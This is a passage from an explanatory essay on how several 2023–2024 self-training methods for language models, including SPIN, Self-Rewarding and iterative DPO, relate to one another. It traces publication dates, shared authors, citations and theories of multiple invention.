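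Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8%, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some of the model's correct verdicts to test how much error would undermine the training. With fidelity reduced to 80.6%, answer quality rose by only 0.3 points. With fidelity at 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0%, it fell to 11.6%. Correcting wrong verdicts instead raised quality to as much as 95.6%.

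Comparing the changing judge with the frozen one shows how much of this damage came from the loop. Both versions made the same first update. At a fidelity of 72.1%, quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. At 17.0%, it fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. A model that trains on bad labels becomes a worse judge, so its next labels are worse. The labels were deliberately corrupted, so these figures don't show whether a changing judge beats a frozen one when the labels are good.

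The collapse can also happen without tampering. Over three ordinary rounds of self-rewarding, the answer quality of Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

Zhu and colleagues' proposed repair takes the opposite approach to Meta-Rewarding by making the judge change less. At the start of each round, they work out which changes to the model's weights would alter its verdicts on 16 sample answers. During training, they halve the part of every update that lies in those directions. With the repair, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 84.4%, with a fidelity of 67.9%. This prevented most of the collapse, but the model still ended up worse than it began. For three larger models that had improved without the repair, it lowered scores by at most 0.3 points.

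## Who knew of whose work: dates, citations and shared authors

Meta-Rewarding explicitly tries to fix shortcomings in Self-Rewarding, and the two papers share four authors. The links between the other papers are harder to establish because many appeared within weeks of each other, and what their authors later wrote about rival work doesn't always show what they knew when they began.

### Eleven papers in eight months

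The table gives the date each paper first appeared on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. The last column lists authors who also worked on an earlier paper in the table.

| First version | Paper or method | Institutions | Authors shared with earlier papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December 2023 | Nash learning | Mostly Google DeepMind | – |
| 18 December 2023 | Xiong and colleagues' iterative method | University of Illinois and others | None |
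| 27 December 2023 | Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO | Meta | None |
| 2 January 2024 | SPIN | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | None |
| 8 January 2024 | SPO | Google Research, Carnegie Mellon | None |
| 18 January 2024 | Self-Rewarding | Meta, New York University | Jing Xu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston, from iterative DPO |
| 7 February 2024 | Online AI feedback | Mostly Google DeepMind | Thomas Mesnard and Bilal Piot, from Nash learning |
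| 13 March 2024 | Online IPO | Google DeepMind | Rémi Munos, Michal Valko, Daniele Calandriello and others, from Nash learning |
| 4 April 2024 | DNO | Microsoft Research | None |
| 1 May 2024 | SPPO | UCLA, Carnegie Mellon | Huizhuo Yuan, Kaixuan Ji and Quanquan Gu, from SPIN |
| 28 July 2024 | Meta-Rewarding | Meta, Berkeley, New York University | Weizhe Yuan, Xu, Sukhbaatar and Weston, from Self-Rewarding |

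Eight of the papers fall into three groups, from Meta, Google DeepMind and UCLA, and no author is in more than one group. (Weizhe Yuan of Self-Rewarding and Huizhuo Yuan of SPIN are different people.) The other three papers, by Xiong and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues, and Rosset and colleagues, share no authors with the rest.

### What counts as evidence

If two papers appear closer together than the later one took to produce, the later team probably did not start from the earlier paper. SPIN's training took about 36 hours on eight processors, so another team could have repeated it within days, but the theorems, extra tests and writing must have taken longer. The gap between publication dates is weak evidence when the teams are colleagues, since they may have discussed an idea months before anyone published it. A long gap doesn't prove influence either, since the later team may never have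 read the earlier paper.

A citation shows that authors knew of a paper by the date of the version that cites it, but not that they used it. A missing citation could mean that they didn't know of the paper, forgot to cite it or didn't want to share credit. Authors also have a reason to call a rival's paper "concurrent", because this protects their own claim to originality.

A shared author is the most direct evidence of a connection between two papers, because anyone who worked on both knew about the first when writing the second. But it can make the papers' ideas seem more alike than they are, since industry papers often have a dozen or more authors, some of whom contribute only to one experiment or to shared software.

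Shared technical details are good evidence of a connection only if two teams would be unlikely to choose them separately. SPIN and Self-Rewarding both set β to 0.1, but that is DPO's default. Both also start each round from the latest weights, whereas Xu and colleagues returned to the SFT model. This match is weak evidence because a developer has only a few sensible places to start. A five-point rubric with the same criteria in the same order is much harder to explain by chance.

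Different derivations of the same formula also suggest independent work, although authors don't always present their ideas in the order they had them. Chen and colleagues derive SPIN's loss from a game, then point out its similarity to DPO with the word "Interestingly", as if they had noticed it afterwards. They may have had the DPO loss in mind much earlier, though, because they built their code on a library of recipes for training methods such as DPO.

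In 2024 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, generally counted papers that had appeared online within two months of a submission as contemporaneous. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper, but authors still had to treat anything that had influenced them as earlier work, however recent it was. The two-month rule therefore does not establish who influenced whom. The first six papers in the table appeared within 48 days of each other, so all of them would be contemporaneous by that standard, including Self-Rewarding and the iterative DPO paper it builds on.

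### Self-Rewarding and iterative DPO

Self-Rewarding appeared 22 days after Xu and colleagues' paper. Three of the earlier paper's four authors also worked on Self-Rewarding, so they knew of the earlier work before it was published. Without this overlap, the short gap would be strong evidence of independence, given the scale of the experiments.

Yuan and colleagues describe their training framework as "similar to that recently introduced" by Xu and colleagues, and credit the same paper for their way of picking preference pairs. Together with the shared authors, these acknowledgments confirm that Self-Rewarding is a follow-on to that work.

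Yuan and colleagues list the Cringe Loss, ReST and Xiong and colleagues' work as other iterative methods, so they don't treat Xu and colleagues as the only inventors of the loop. Xu and colleagues' paper came out nine days after Xiong and colleagues', shares no authors with it and has a different starting point, which all supports the earlier conclusion that the two groups worked separately.

### SPIN and iterative DPO

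SPIN appeared six days after Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO paper, from a different institution and with no authors in common. It has the same loop of sampling and retraining and almost the same loss, but its early text doesn't cite their paper. Six days over the New Year might have been enough to rerun the training, but hardly enough to develop the theory, run the experiments and write the paper.

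The UCLA team's own earlier research is also a plausible origin of SPIN. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues connect SPIN to boosting, which combines weak learners into a strong one. They also cite a 2022 theory paper, *Self-training converts weak learners to strong learners in mixture models*, which showed that self-training could turn a weak learner into a strong one in a simplified setting without more labelled data. Zixiang Chen and Quanquan Gu worked on both papers, and SPIN's full title, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, closely follows the older one. None of this background depends on Xu and colleagues' work.

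The early comparison with DPO fits this account. Chen and colleagues wrote that "DPO implements a single-iteration approach", although Xu and colleagues had just run it for several rounds. They also argued that DPO requires the chosen answer in each pair to be better than the rejected one, while SPIN only requires that the dataset's answers as a whole be distinguishable from the model's. A team that had started from iterative DPO would probably not have explained its method this way.

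SPIN was therefore probably independent of the iterative DPO paper, but it was not independent of DPO itself, which Chen and colleagues cite, discuss and use as a baseline.

### How SPIN's citations changed

Chen and colleagues posted three versions of SPIN, and the citations changed only in the last one.

| Version | Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Self-Rewarding | Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
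| 2 January 2024 | Not cited | Not yet public | Not cited |
| 12 February 2024 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| 14 June 2024 | Cited | Called concurrent | Not cited |

The early text already named two other papers as concurrent: *Beyond Human Data*, the follow-up to ReST, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Chen and colleagues contrast SPIN with both because it needs neither right-or-wrong feedback on answers nor a second model. *Beyond Human Data* and at least one other work in their reference list date from December 2023, so the team was still following new papers shortly before it published. It is easy to understand why they missed a paper that appeared on 27 December, but a little more surprising that they missed Nash learning, which had been public since 1 December.

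The February revision appeared 25 days after Self-Rewarding but did not mention it. The file was the same size as the first version, so the changes were probably minor. The June revision was for ICML, another major machine-learning conference. Besides the two new citations, it added a discussion of Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI feedback, which was not in the early reference list. Authors often add related work at this stage because reviewers ask for it. Reviewers may have done so here, but their requests would not change what the team knew in January.

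### SPIN and Self-Rewarding

The two best-known papers, SPIN and Self-Rewarding, appeared 16 days apart. In Self-Rewarding, Yuan and colleagues write that SPIN "recently showed they can avoid reward models entirely", and describe its framework as similar to iterative DPO. This wording comes from a revised version, so they knew of SPIN by the time of that revision but may not have known of it by 18 January, when the first version appeared.

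The Meta team shows little sign of having used SPIN, even if they read it on the day it appeared. They built on earlier Meta projects and didn't adopt SPIN's self-play game or its rule for choosing the losing answer. They mention SPIN only as an alternative, and object that it needs a human answer to every prompt and can't make a model better than those answers.

Self-Rewarding could have influenced SPIN only through private contact, because SPIN was public first. The teams share no authors, and SPIN has no model judge or other feature that suggests such influence. The description "concurrent" is therefore fair, even though Chen and colleagues added it five months after Self-Rewarding appeared.

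It is less clear that the pair counts as independent invention because, although both methods use the DPO loss and repeated rounds, each team contributed a different way to avoid collecting new preference labels.

### Was SPIN the first to use self-play?

Chen and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use self-play to improve large language models.

Munos and colleagues published Nash learning 32 days before SPIN, and one of their experiments trained a language model entirely against itself. On a plain reading, the claim that SPIN was first is therefore wrong.

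A narrower claim could still be true. Munos and colleagues needed a preference model to decide which answer won, while SPIN has no judge. Among the papers discussed here, SPIN was the first to train a language model against its own previous checkpoint using only an existing SFT dataset. Chen and colleagues may have meant something like this when they compared their approach to AlphaGo Zero, but they didn't limit their claim in that way.

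The mistake was understandable in January, since Nash learning was new and its title doesn't mention self-play. The June version of SPIN kept the claim and still did not cite Nash learning, which is harder to excuse because three of SPIN's five authors had published SPPO six weeks earlier. SPPO cites Nash learning and uses the same kind of preference game.

The evidence suggests that SPIN and Nash learning were developed separately, since their games have different aims and lead to different losses. It also suggests that the claim of priority is inaccurate.

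### Nash learning and SPO

The SPO paper appeared 38 days after the Nash learning paper. Both teams treated preferences as a game and had connections to Google, so they could have been in private contact. However, the papers share no authors and develop the idea differently. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues changed the opponent, while in SPO, Swamy and colleagues had one model play both sides.

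SPO's theory and experiments would have been hard to produce in 38 days, so the two methods were probably developed separately. Neither team invented the game itself, and teams that read the same older theory can easily arrive at similar methods independently.

### Google's online methods

Online AI feedback appeared 20 days after Self-Rewarding, and Guo and colleagues describe Self-Rewarding as concurrent work. That seems right, because their experiments included several losses, several sizes of judge and comparisons by human raters, which would be a lot to complete in 20 days. Their judge also compared answers, whereas Self-Rewarding's scored them with a rubric.

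The work most similar to online AI feedback is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an earlier Google project. Guo and colleagues kept its way of judging pairs and dropped the separate reward model. They also cite Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO. Their method is therefore best understood as a follow-on to earlier work on AI feedback, developed separately from Self-Rewarding.

The paper on online AI feedback shares two authors, Mesnard and Piot, with the one on Nash learning. They certainly knew about the preference game, but online AI feedback doesn't use it, so shared authors alone don't show that one paper built on another. Five weeks later, Calandriello and colleagues connected online AI feedback with the preference game in their paper on online IPO. That paper drew on both earlier projects and shared authors with them, so it was follow-on work, although its proof about the equilibrium was new.

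### DNO and SPPO

DNO appeared 11 weeks after Self-Rewarding and three months after SPIN, long enough to build on both. Rosset and colleagues adapted Self-Rewarding's rubric for GPT-4 Turbo and ran SPIN as a comparison. The shared rubric is stronger evidence of influence than the shared training loop, because a team could have derived the loop from several older papers.

The DNO researchers arrived at iterative DPO through their own theory, but they already knew that such methods existed, so DNO is follow-on work.

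SPPO is a harder case because Wu and colleagues say they developed it independently of SPO. SPO had been public for almost four months when SPPO appeared, so the dates neither support nor contradict their claim. Both projects had researchers at Carnegie Mellon, but SPPO's loss has no counterpart in SPO's reinforcement-learning method. The shared name is also slight evidence of independence, because a team that had started from SPO would be unlikely to choose the same full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization, for a different method.

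The claim that SPPO was developed independently of SPO is believable, but that doesn't make SPPO independent of the rest of the literature. Three of its authors had also worked on SPIN, and every part of the method except the loss already existed.

### Who supplied each part

The next table separates the methods into their main parts. A part is "borrowed" if the researchers credit an earlier source or reuse its material. It is "derived" if they reached it by their own argument, although something similar already existed, and "new" if it has no clear precedent among the papers discussed here.

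| Method | Loop | Losing answer | Judge | Judge training | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | Borrowed: reinforcement learning | Either answer can lose | Borrowed: a preference model | Borrowed: comparisons labelled in advance | Borrowed, with a new training method |
| Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Borrowed from the Cringe Loss, then combined with DPO | New: the lowest-scoring of four samples | Borrowed: AlpacaFarm's reward model | None added | None |
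| SPIN | Derived from self-play | New: always the model's own answer | None | None | Derived, with GANs as a precedent |
| SPO | Borrowed: reinforcement learning | Any attempt can lose | Simulated preferences | None | Borrowed, with a new one-model method |
| Self-Rewarding | Borrowed from iterative DPO | Borrowed from iterative DPO | Self-rating borrowed from backtranslation, with a new rubric | New: judging examples alongside answering examples | None |
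| Online AI feedback | Derived: new pairs at every step | Either answer can lose | Borrowed from RLAIF | None | None |
| DNO | Derived from the game | New: must trail the winner by a set margin | GPT-4 Turbo, with a rubric borrowed from Self-Rewarding | None | Borrowed, with a new derivation |
| SPPO | Derived from the game | New: a separate target for each answer | Borrowed: PairRM | None | Borrowed, with a new loss |
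| Meta-Rewarding | Borrowed from Self-Rewarding | New: length decides between similar scores | Borrowed from Self-Rewarding | New: preference pairs of judgments | None |

The labels simplify some borderline cases. SPIN's rule for the losing answer is a new way to make DPO pairs, but the Cringe Loss had already used a model's own bad outputs as negative examples. Meta-Rewarding's rule for answer length modifies the rule it inherited, while its pairs of judgments have no equivalent in the other methods.

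## Whether DPO and model judges explain the timing

Several of these groups worked separately, yet six of the eleven papers appeared within seven weeks. The simplest explanation is a common cause, the availability of DPO and model judges. By late 2023, anyone with a few graphics processors could use DPO to train on preference pairs, and a prompted model could pick the winner of each pair. An obvious next step was to combine them by sampling some answers, having a model pick the best, running DPO and repeating.

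### Judging between rounds

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer during training. With PPO, developers typically run four models at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the score. A reward model reads an answer once and outputs a number, while a prompted judge that explains its verdicts generates the explanation token by token, which delays the next training step.

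DPO instead trains on saved preference pairs. A developer can sample all the answers for a round, shut down the model that generated them, run the judge in large batches, and then start training. Xu and colleagues draw the same contrast between RLHF, which labels samples during training, and their own method, which labels a finished model's answers.

The pairs for Self-Rewarding's first DPO round took nearly 48,000 judgments, not counting those for prompts that produced no usable pair. Each judgment included up to 100 words of justification. Yuan and colleagues could collect all the judgments before the first training step and reuse them to repeat the round with a different β. With PPO, a new setting would have led to new answers, which would have needed new judgments.

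Still, the amount of computation a model judge required was not an absolute barrier. In 2022, Constitutional AI trained a reward model on the judge's verdicts, so the slow judge was needed only once. Google's online AI feedback instead used its judge throughout training, with 256 verdicts before every update. DPO made the combination simpler and reduced the computation, but a large company could have managed without it.

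### The other tools of 2023

Smaller groups also needed a good model to start from. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Mistral AI released Mistral-7B in September. SPIN showed that eight graphics processors are enough to train a model of Mistral's size.

In October, a team at Hugging Face published the recipe for the chat model Zephyr, whose SFT version Chen and colleagues used as SPIN's starting point. After SFT, the team trained Zephyr with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. Zephyr therefore already combined DPO with a model judge. The later loop differed only in that the answers came from the model being trained and the training ran more than once. DNO and SPPO both took prompts from UltraFeedback.

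There was also evidence that a model's labels could replace people's. AlpacaFarm, public since May 2023, offers both human preferences and simulated ones from prompted models. Xu and colleagues list results for each:

| Method | Human preferences | Simulated preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| DPO, one round | 50.2% | 46.8% |
| Pairwise Cringe, two rounds | 54.7% | 54.5% |

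Simulated preferences lowered DPO's score by 3.4 points but barely changed the iterative method's. A model judge also graded the test, which may have favoured models trained on simulated preferences. But anyone choosing a method in late 2023 could see that machine labels worked. They could then test the result within hours on benchmarks graded by GPT-4, without hiring raters.

DPO and model judges determined how early each project could start, but not when it would finish. Xu and colleagues needed nothing newer than DPO, so their paper could have appeared months earlier. The main outside components of Self-Rewarding were available by August 2023. Only SPIN relied on a model released that autumn, and its method would have worked with an older one.

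The conference calendar may partly explain why the papers appeared so close together. SPIN and Self-Rewarding were both published at ICML 2024, whose submission deadline was 1 February. Researchers often post a paper online around the time they submit it, so projects that started months apart can appear at about the same time.

### When an ingredient was missing

If DPO and prompted judges together caused these inventions, similar methods should be rare wherever one of the two was missing.

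| Work | Date | DPO loss | Prompted model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cringe loop | November 2022 | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | No | Yes |
| Nash learning | December 2023 | No | No |
| Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) | December 2023 | Yes | No |
| SPIN | January 2024 | Yes | No |
| Self-Rewarding | January 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Online AI feedback | February 2024 | Yes | Yes |

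Self-Rewarding and OAIF both combined DPO with a model judge. DNO and Meta-Rewarding did too, but they came later and used parts of Self-Rewarding. In its strict form, then, the argument that DPO and model judges were a common cause explains only why two separate papers appeared 20 days apart. Even those two had precedents inside their own companies, since Meta had used self-rating for instruction backtranslation and Google had used model judgments for RLAIF.

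The clearest counterexample is Nash learning, which used reinforcement learning and a trained preference model, both available well before DPO. SPO, a month later, didn't need DPO or a prompted judge either. Something else must explain why two groups turned to preference games that winter.

Retraining a model on its own labelled answers had already worked a year earlier in the Cringe loop, so DPO may have mattered more because it was popular than because it made the loop possible. Xu and colleagues note that developers had come to prefer pairwise comparisons to the good-or-bad labels that the original Cringe Loss used. Once the loop could use DPO, other groups could run it with the data and software they already had.

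SPIN fits a weaker version of the argument, in which DPO alone explains the timing. The DPO loss accepts any pair of answers, so a developer can use a simple rule to pick the winner. Xu and colleagues had also used such a rule, in an experiment on repetitive text. GPT-2 continued each passage twice, once normally and once with a setting that blocks repetition. If the normal continuation repeated a 3-gram, a run of three words or word pieces, it became the rejected answer. This gave 49,285 pairs without any judge. DPO reduced the model's average from about 15 repeats per answer to close to the human rate of 0.9.

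Using models as judges was not new either. Constitutional AI did so in 2022, but with a company's private models. By late 2023, a university group could pay for GPT-4's judgments or download ratings that someone else had paid for.

The common-cause argument therefore explains who could take part and why seven of the eleven papers used the DPO loss. It also explains why follow-on work came so quickly, since a team could replace the judge or the rule for making pairs and keep everything else. It does much less to explain where the distinctive ideas came from.

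### What the history of invention suggests

The argument that DPO and model judges explain the timing has the same form as one William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made in 1922. They listed 148 independent discoveries of the same thing, which sociologists call "multiples". According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

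In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those with only one known discoverer. On this view, someone else would eventually have found SPIN's rule.

Merton writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the same problem. For SPIN and Self-Rewarding, that problem was dependence on human data. Chen and colleagues begin with the cost of this data, and Yuan and colleagues with the limits it places on training. The shared problem accounts for the two methods better than a shared tool does, because the teams solved it in such different ways.

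Merton also warns that this inevitability holds only under poorly understood conditions. Historians usually know who succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of discoveries made more than once show that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. The eleven papers have the same weakness as evidence, because they are grouped for their similarity. A fairer test would list the ideas that DPO and model judges made possible in 2023 and count how many attracted more than one team.

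American courts similarly treat simultaneous invention as strong evidence of what an ordinarily skilled person could do, but not as decisive proof that an idea was obvious, according to IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* (2019). That seems about right for iterative DPO. Two groups published it nine days apart, and the DPO paper had already raised the possibility of self-labelling, but a combination is easier to call obvious after someone has shown that it works.

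Merton thought that when several people make the same discovery independently, this also helps confirm it, though he acknowledged that people sometimes make the same mistake independently. That risk is high here, because GPT-4's bias toward long answers could have led every group that used it as a grader to the same error.

### Five inventions or one?

Many multiple inventions look identical only when described roughly. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kilby connected his circuit's parts with fine wires, whereas Noyce laid metal lines directly onto the chip, which was far easier to manufacture. Their inventions were the same if described as "several components on one piece of semiconductor", but not if the description includes the wiring. INSEAD Knowledge similarly writes of scientific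 papers that "some paper twins are more identical than others".

The number of independent inventions among the eleven papers also depends on how narrowly the invention is described. Each row of the table adds a condition to the row above, and "separate arrivals" excludes papers that took the described combination from an earlier paper.

| Description | Papers that fit | Separate arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
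| Trains a language model on comparisons that include its own new answers | 10 | 5: Nash learning, Xiong and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, SPIN, online AI feedback |
| Uses DPO or its close relative IPO | 8 | 4: the same, without Nash learning |
| Has a model pick the winner | 7 | 3: the same, without SPIN |
| Prompts a language model to do this, instead of using a reward or preference model | 4 | 2: Self-Rewarding, online AI feedback |
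| Uses the model being trained as the judge | 2 | 1: Self-Rewarding |

SPO is missing from the table because Swamy and colleagues didn't test it on language models. Self-Rewarding counts as a separate arrival only in the fourth row because it took its loop from Xu and colleagues but added the prompted judge independently of Google. Some of the counts are debatable. For example, Guo and colleagues cite iterative DPO, so a stricter count would leave online AI feedback out of the first three rows.

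The third row is probably the fairest basis for calling these methods the same invention, since a developer could swap one for another without changing the basic procedure. A description looser than the first row's, such as "a model learns from its own graded answers", would also include the Cringe loop and ReST. That would spread the inventions over more than a year, leaving no winter cluster to explain.

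### Older ideas and private conversations

Self-play is much older than DPO. Chen and colleagues trace it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on teaching a computer to play checkers, and cite the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero as later examples. They also cite self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced. These ideas help explain the form SPIN took, but researchers had known them for years, so they can't explain the timing on their own.

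The groups also did not all start from the same older idea. Yuan and colleagues justify using one model for both answering and judging by pointing to multitask learning, in which practice at one task can help with another. For this they cite, among other papers, a 2008 paper by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, and Weston also worked on Self-Rewarding. If AlphaGo had been the common source, Self-Rewarding would probably look more like a game.

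Ideas can also spread through preprints, talks and people changing jobs. The clearest case is the step from iterative DPO to Self-Rewarding within Meta. The Meta, Google DeepMind and UCLA groups shared no authors, but that doesn't rule out a conversation or an unpublished talk. NeurIPS met in mid-December 2023, and DPO was a runner-up for one of its main awards. The conference came too late to have inspired work as extensive as SPIN, but researchers could have heard there that others were close to publishing.

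News that another team is nearly finished could shorten the gap between papers without anyone copying a method. Merton describes how the fear of being beaten leads scientists to publish early. Two papers may then appear within days of each other, even if one project started months before the other.

### How long a secret would have lasted

The short gaps suggest that none of these groups could have kept its method to itself for long, and this is largely true of iterative DPO. If Meta had never published it, the version by Xiong and colleagues would still have been public. If Self-Rewarding had stayed private, the online AI feedback paper, published 20 days later, would still have shown how to combine DPO with a prompted judge.

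There is no such measurement for the more distinctive methods, because none of the other papers independently uses SPIN's rule that the model's own answer always loses, or combines DPO with a model that scores its own answers. Other teams might still have developed these methods soon afterwards. Nobody can tell when, because once the methods were public, anyone working on the same idea had a reason to build on the published version or drop the project.

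Even when two groups publish separate papers, the time between the papers can differ from the time one group had the method to itself. For example, a company might have a working method in June and publish it in December, while a university group discovers it in November and publishes a week after the company. The papers would appear one week apart, but the company would have had the method to itself for five months. Publication dates alone don't show whether this happened or both groups finished at the same time.

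The number of teams at work also matters, as Merton's warning about unseen failures implies. Suppose each of n rival teams has an independent chance p of finding the method in any month. The chance that none of them has found it after m months is

$$(1-p)^{nm}$$

If each rival team independently has a 5% chance of finding the method each month, the chance that none has found it after six months is about 5% with ten rivals and 54% with two. Nobody knows how many teams were trying to combine DPO with a model's own answers in late 2023, and only those that succeeded appear in the published papers.

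The British scientist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, and Merton used him as evidence that others will eventually repeat a hidden discovery. The delay can vary widely. Cavendish found the law of electric force in the early 1770s, a little over a decade before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it. He found what is now called Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it.

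Iterative DPO was easier to rediscover because its parts were already public. A method that depended on a private loss function, an unusual dataset or a much better judge could have stayed exclusive for longer, even if rivals had guessed the general idea. The time between these papers is therefore weak evidence of how long a method like that would stay exclusive.
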